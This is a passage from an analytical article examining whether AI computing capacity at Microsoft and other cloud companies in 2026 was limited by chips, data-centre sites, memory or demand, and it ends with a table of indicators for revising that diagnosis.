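Hood's explanation leaves open whether the suppliers lacked sites or chips. Microsoft didn't name the suppliers, but Aterio used satellite images to look for likely candidates (ServerNews 2026, citing Business Insider). IREN, a neocloud, is building four data centres in Texas for Microsoft under a $9.7 billion contract. A 21 October image of one of them, Horizon 4, shows no backup generators or cooling equipment, so IREN may not finish it this year. An equipment shortage had already delayed Horizon 1, which Microsoft accepted in August.

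Aterio's other candidate is the Nebius campus in Vineland, where it thinks roughly 140 MW could slip into 2027 after the trouble over generators and fuel cells. All of these problems, including the missing chillers, are with the sites, so extra GPUs wouldn't have solved them.

IREN's accounts fit this explanation. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) reports that the company earned $200 million from AI cloud services in its latest quarter and pushed its target of more than $4 billion in annualised revenue back to 2027. Four such quarters would bring in $800 million, a fifth of the target.

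Hood said that 75% of Microsoft's spending went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, compared with 66% in the three previous quarters, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft опубликовала квартальный отчёт*. That 75% comes to about $34 billion, close to the $33 billion Microsoft would have spent on such assets if it had spent the expected $50 billion and kept to the usual 66%. So purchases of computers seem to have gone roughly to plan, and the shortfall was in buildings and long leases. This is only suggestive, because Microsoft may count some GPU rental contracts as short-lived assets.

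Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described the same problem a year earlier, in 2025, when he said that Microsoft had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked power and finished data centres. He was describing hardware the company already had, and he had no obvious reason to advertise the problem, so his statement is strong evidence for 2025, but it doesn't show how many chips are waiting now.

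### How many chips is Microsoft running?

Microsoft had about 2.2 million AI chips installed in its data centres, according to internal documents reported by the Guardian on 17 August 2026. The company's target had been 1.8 million by the end of 2024, so if it met that target, it added only about 400,000 in more than a year and a half.

The Guardian compared the count of 2.2 million chips with estimates based on power. Microsoft had about 5 GW of data centres in 2024 and has since reported adding another 5 GW. If all 10 GW served AI, it would have about 6.4 million chips, a figure that Xataka's *Los hiperescaladores tienen miles de chips de IA* (2026) compares with the count. But much of the older capacity runs ordinary cloud services. ServerNews also relays a lower estimate of about 4 million chips, based on 1.23 GW of AI capacity in 2024 plus the new 5 GW.

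Both estimates allow roughly 1.56 kW per chip, including cooling. A GPU in a GB300 rack needs about 2.7 kW, using Epoch AI's allowances for other IT equipment and a peak PUE of 1.2, so a site full of them would hold fewer chips than the estimates assume.

Calculating power from the number of chips avoids part of this problem. According to the documents, fewer than half a million of the installed chips were NVIDIA's Blackwell models, the generation that includes the GB300. At 2.7 kW each, half a million would need about 1.35 GW. The other 1.7 million, at 1.56 kW each, would need 2.65 GW. The total of 4 GW is about two-thirds of the 6.2 GW in the lower estimate, which leaves around 2.2 GW without AI chips.

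There are several ways to explain those 2.2 GW:

- The buildings may be finished but waiting for chips.
- Microsoft may have counted capacity that wasn't yet energised. It said in April that its Fairwater site in Wisconsin was coming online, but satellite images showed only part of it working.
- Some of the new capacity may serve customers who don't need AI chips.
- The documents may leave out data centres that Microsoft runs for OpenAI.

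Only the first would be a chip shortage. Microsoft said the Guardian's estimates were inaccurate because the company uses many kinds of chip from several manufacturers, but it didn't say which figures were wrong.

Company sources also told the Guardian that the number of AI chips had hardly changed over the past year. But sales at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, were 48% higher in the September quarter than a year earlier. Sales could grow without many more chips in Microsoft's own buildings, because newer chips do more work and Microsoft also rents capacity from other companies. Even so, growth that fast suggests that the sources' count is incomplete. Settling the question would require the numbers of chips Microsoft has bought and installed as of the same date.

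### Memory, processors and delivery times

AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. The companies that make it also make memory for PCs and phones, so AI competes with other products for their production capacity. Microsoft's revenue from Windows licences and devices fell 22% in the September quarter, and its Xbox hardware revenue fell 14%. The Daily Upside's *Microsoft Remains the Adult in the AI Room* connects both declines to high prices caused by the AI industry's demand for memory. Nadella also blamed the memory shortage for weak PC sales.

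Memory is scarce, but AI companies may still have enough chips because they can outbid PC makers. If they get all the memory they want, the whole shortage falls on PCs. On the July earnings call, Hood said Microsoft was dealing with higher component prices by using its hardware more efficiently and reflecting the costs in new contracts, according to StatementDog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. That suggests Microsoft was paying more for components, but some may also have been unavailable.

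The availability of memory can also help test whether there is a shortage of sites. Singh (2026), in *Explained*, cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that US data-centre developers will be 32 GW short of the power they need through 2028, a shortfall of 34%. The bank warned that the delays could reduce demand for memory and other components. If late sites were forcing AI companies to postpone many orders, memory should have become easier to buy, but Nadella was still describing a shortage at the end of October.

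This counts against sites being the only limit, but the test reacts slowly because a company that accepts racks early, as Amazon does, keeps using up memory even when its sites are late.

The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most advanced processors. In August 2026 Microsoft was in talks with TSMC about capacity to make more than 300,000 of Microsoft's next Maia AI chips for delivery in 2027, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft plans to ramp up AI chip output, targets 300,000 units* (2026). That is about 14% of the Guardian's chip count. The talks show that a large buyer has to arrange production well ahead, which is consistent with busy factories. But Microsoft might want its own chips so that it can pay less or depend less on NVIDIA, so the talks are weak evidence of a shortage.

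The delivery time for a new order would be better evidence, provided the buyer is known. As with gas turbines, a company with a reserved place in the production schedule waits less than a new customer. AWS can receive $3 billion of racks a month while a small neocloud waits most of a year. The record should also show whether the quote covers a bare processor or a complete rack, because a manufacturer can't ship a rack until its last part arrives.

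Chip makers' sales figures don't show whether the chips are in use, because a rack in a warehouse adds as much to NVIDIA's revenue as one that is running. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) quotes *The Wall Street Journal* columnist Asa Fitch, who finds it curious that chip makers aren't warning about data-centre delays. One possible reason is that they can't tell how much of the planned capacity developers are building.

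### Is there enough demand?

Microsoft's autumn results make weak demand the least likely of the four explanations. Microsoft told investors that Azure's sales grew by 41% in the year to June 2026. Growth was 43% in the quarter to June and 48% in the quarter to September, and the company expects 49–50% in the quarter to December. Hood said in July that demand still far exceeded supply.

Amazon's figures are similar. AWS's revenue grew by 37% in the second quarter to $42.2 billion, and customers had signed contracts for another $496 billion of services, almost three years of revenue at that quarter's rate. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in October that the company had a clear view of demand for AI computing through 2029.

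Executives benefit from saying that demand exceeds supply, because it justifies their spending. Revenue is harder to dismiss, though some of it depends on very few customers. Microsoft's commercial arrangements with OpenAI brought in $10 billion in the September quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's total sales, up from about 7% in the previous fiscal year. If OpenAI ran short of money, demand at Microsoft could weaken quickly. Signed contracts would offer limited protection, because customers might be unable to honour them.

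Fast growth also limits how severe the shortage can have been, because a cloud company can't sell computing it doesn't have. Higher prices and better software can explain part of a 48% rise in sales, but much of it must have come from new capacity. Dan Ives, an analyst at Yorkville Ives, concluded after the October results that "the capacity landed and demand filled it." Late sites seem to have kept Microsoft from growing even faster than it did.

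### Over $200 billion in warehouses?

In September 2026 the writer Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI build-out, estimated that $200 billion to $300 billion of chips across the industry were in storage or without power. He based this on "construction in progress", an item in company accounts for assets that aren't yet ready for use. It can include servers awaiting installation, but it also includes unfinished buildings, substations and cooling equipment.

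Construction in progress can be large even when no chips are late. Suppose a company invests a steady $100 billion a year, with about $68 billion going to computers and $32 billion to buildings and utility works, as in Epoch AI's cost estimate. Each building takes 18 months, with the spending spread evenly, so each dollar spent on it stays in construction in progress for an average of nine months. Each computer stays there for three months.

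| What happens | Buildings in the account | Computers in the account | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything runs to plan | $24 billion | $17 billion | $41 billion |
| Buildings take 30 months | $40 billion | $17 billion | $57 billion |
| Computers wait nine months | $24 billion | $51 billion | $75 billion |

When everything is on time, buildings make up more than half of the account, although they cost less than half as much as the computers. The total also rises by $16 billion if construction slows and the company delays its chip orders to match. Only a breakdown of the account would show whether any of the increase came from stored chips, and companies rarely publish one in enough detail.

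The $17 billion of computers isn't a sign of trouble either. To guess which chips a site contains, Epoch AI assumes a lag of one quarter between a chip's sale and its deployment, which would leave a quarter's purchases in transit at any time. That lag is a reasonable starting point, though it isn't a measured average.

The same reasoning applies to the industry. Xataka puts the 2026 AI spending plans of four large technology companies at $760 billion, or $190 billion a quarter. If they all spent 66–75% on short-lived assets, as Microsoft has lately done, they would buy $125 billion to $143 billion of computers a quarter. About that much would be in transit even without delays. This normal amount could therefore account for 40–70% of Zitron's estimate, before counting other buyers such as Oracle and the neoclouds.

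A similar check uses NVIDIA's quarterly data-centre revenue, which covers all of NVIDIA's customers but leaves out chips from Google, Amazon and AMD. In both checks, the useful measure is how many months' worth of purchases companies haven't installed. If purchases double and the lag before installation stays at three months, the value of uninstalled chips also doubles, even though no chip waits longer.

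Zitron's estimate is also very large when converted to power. At $26 billion per GW, $200 billion to $300 billion of computers would need 7.7 to 11.5 GW of IT power. The 96 sites on Epoch AI's list total 15.1 GW. Amazon, one of the world's largest buyers, had known early receipts of about $11 billion from August to October, roughly 4–6% of the estimate. Its warehouses may hold other hardware, but reaching the estimate would still take many more companies with far bigger stocks.

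Construction in progress can't support a figure of $200 billion, because most of the account could consist of unfinished buildings and chips in normal transit to a site. The real figure could still be large, since racks were certainly waiting at Amazon and chips had been waiting at Microsoft.

### One campus over four quarters

The diagnosis for a single site can change within a year. The table shows four quarters at the hypothetical campus described earlier, which had 60 MW energised, a peak PUE of 1.2 and cooling that limited it to 40 MW of IT power. Idle energised power is in MW at the grid connection, and everything else is in MW of IT power.

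| Quarter | Power | Cooling | Halls | Chips | Usable | What binds | Undeployed chips | Idle energised power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 55 | 70 | 40 | Cooling | 30 | 12 |
| 2 | 50 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 50 | Power | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 50 | 80 | 85 | 60 | 50 | Power | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 83 | 80 | 85 | 60 | 60 | Chips | 0 | 28 |

In the second quarter the owner installs 20 MW of chillers, and grid power becomes the limit. The owner adds more cooling and another hall in the third quarter, but the site still can't run any more racks. The owner still has 20 MW of racks in storage and sends half of them to another campus that can run them immediately.

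The utility energises the remaining 40 MW in the fourth quarter. The campus could now power 83 MW of computers and cool 80 MW, but it has chips for only 60 MW. Buying another 20 MW of chips would cost about $520 million and raise usable IT power to 80 MW, where cooling would be the limit again.

If chips take two quarters to arrive, the owner should have ordered them in the second quarter. It had 20 MW of racks in storage then, so a finance department would probably have refused. But the right decision depended on the date of the grid connection, not on how many racks were idle. This is one reason a company may sensibly buy chips while it still has others in storage.

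Idle energised power alone is misleading here. It is 12 MW in the first quarter, when the campus has too many chips, and 28 MW in the fourth, when it has too few. The number of undeployed chips distinguishes the two situations.

Annual averages would hide the changes. Over the year, the campus averaged about 58 MW of power, 65 MW of cooling, 73 MW of halls and 65 MW of chips. The smallest of these is 58 MW, which would suggest that power was the limit all year. The campus actually averaged 50 MW, and power was the limit in only two of the four quarters.

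### What to monitor

In late 2026 the evidence best fits a shortage of powered sites, at least at Amazon and some of Microsoft's suppliers. Memory supply is also tight, so chips could become the limit once more sites open. The table lists the readings that would change this diagnosis.

| Indicator | Source | Frequency | Typical delay | Main distortion | Reading that would change the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
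| Months of chip purchases not yet installed | Company accounts, chip makers' revenue, leaks | Quarterly | 1–2 months | Construction in progress includes buildings | Three months or less, with powered halls empty: too few chips |
| Delivery time for a new chip order | Quotes from server makers | Monthly | Days | Large customers have reserved supply | Longer waits while stored racks run down: too few chips |
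| Rental price for a fixed chip and contract | Cloud price lists and brokers | Weekly | Days | New models make old ones cheaper | A fall per unit of computing on all models while spare chips increase: too little demand |
| Vacancy in powered halls | Property brokers | Quarterly | 1–3 months | Halls leased early, or without liquid cooling | A rise in large, liquid-cooled blocks while rental prices stay high: too few chips |
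| Premium for early power | Land sales, new leases, on-site power contracts | Irregular | Months | Location and land quality also affect the price | No premium while rental prices stay high: too few chips |
| Idle energised megawatts | Grid operators such as ERCOT | Monthly | About a month | Cryptocurrency mines, and sites still filling up | A rise at AI sites more than a year old: too few chips or too little demand |
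| Cloud revenue growth | Company results | Quarterly | About a month | Growth can't exceed new capacity for long | Slower growth while capacity rises quickly: too little demand |

These figures are published with different delays. A rental price from this week and a vacancy rate from the summer may reflect different bottlenecks, so an analyst should compare readings from the same quarter. When one indicator changes, the analyst should check the others. Two indicators moving together for two quarters are a much better reason to revise the diagnosis than one dramatic headline.
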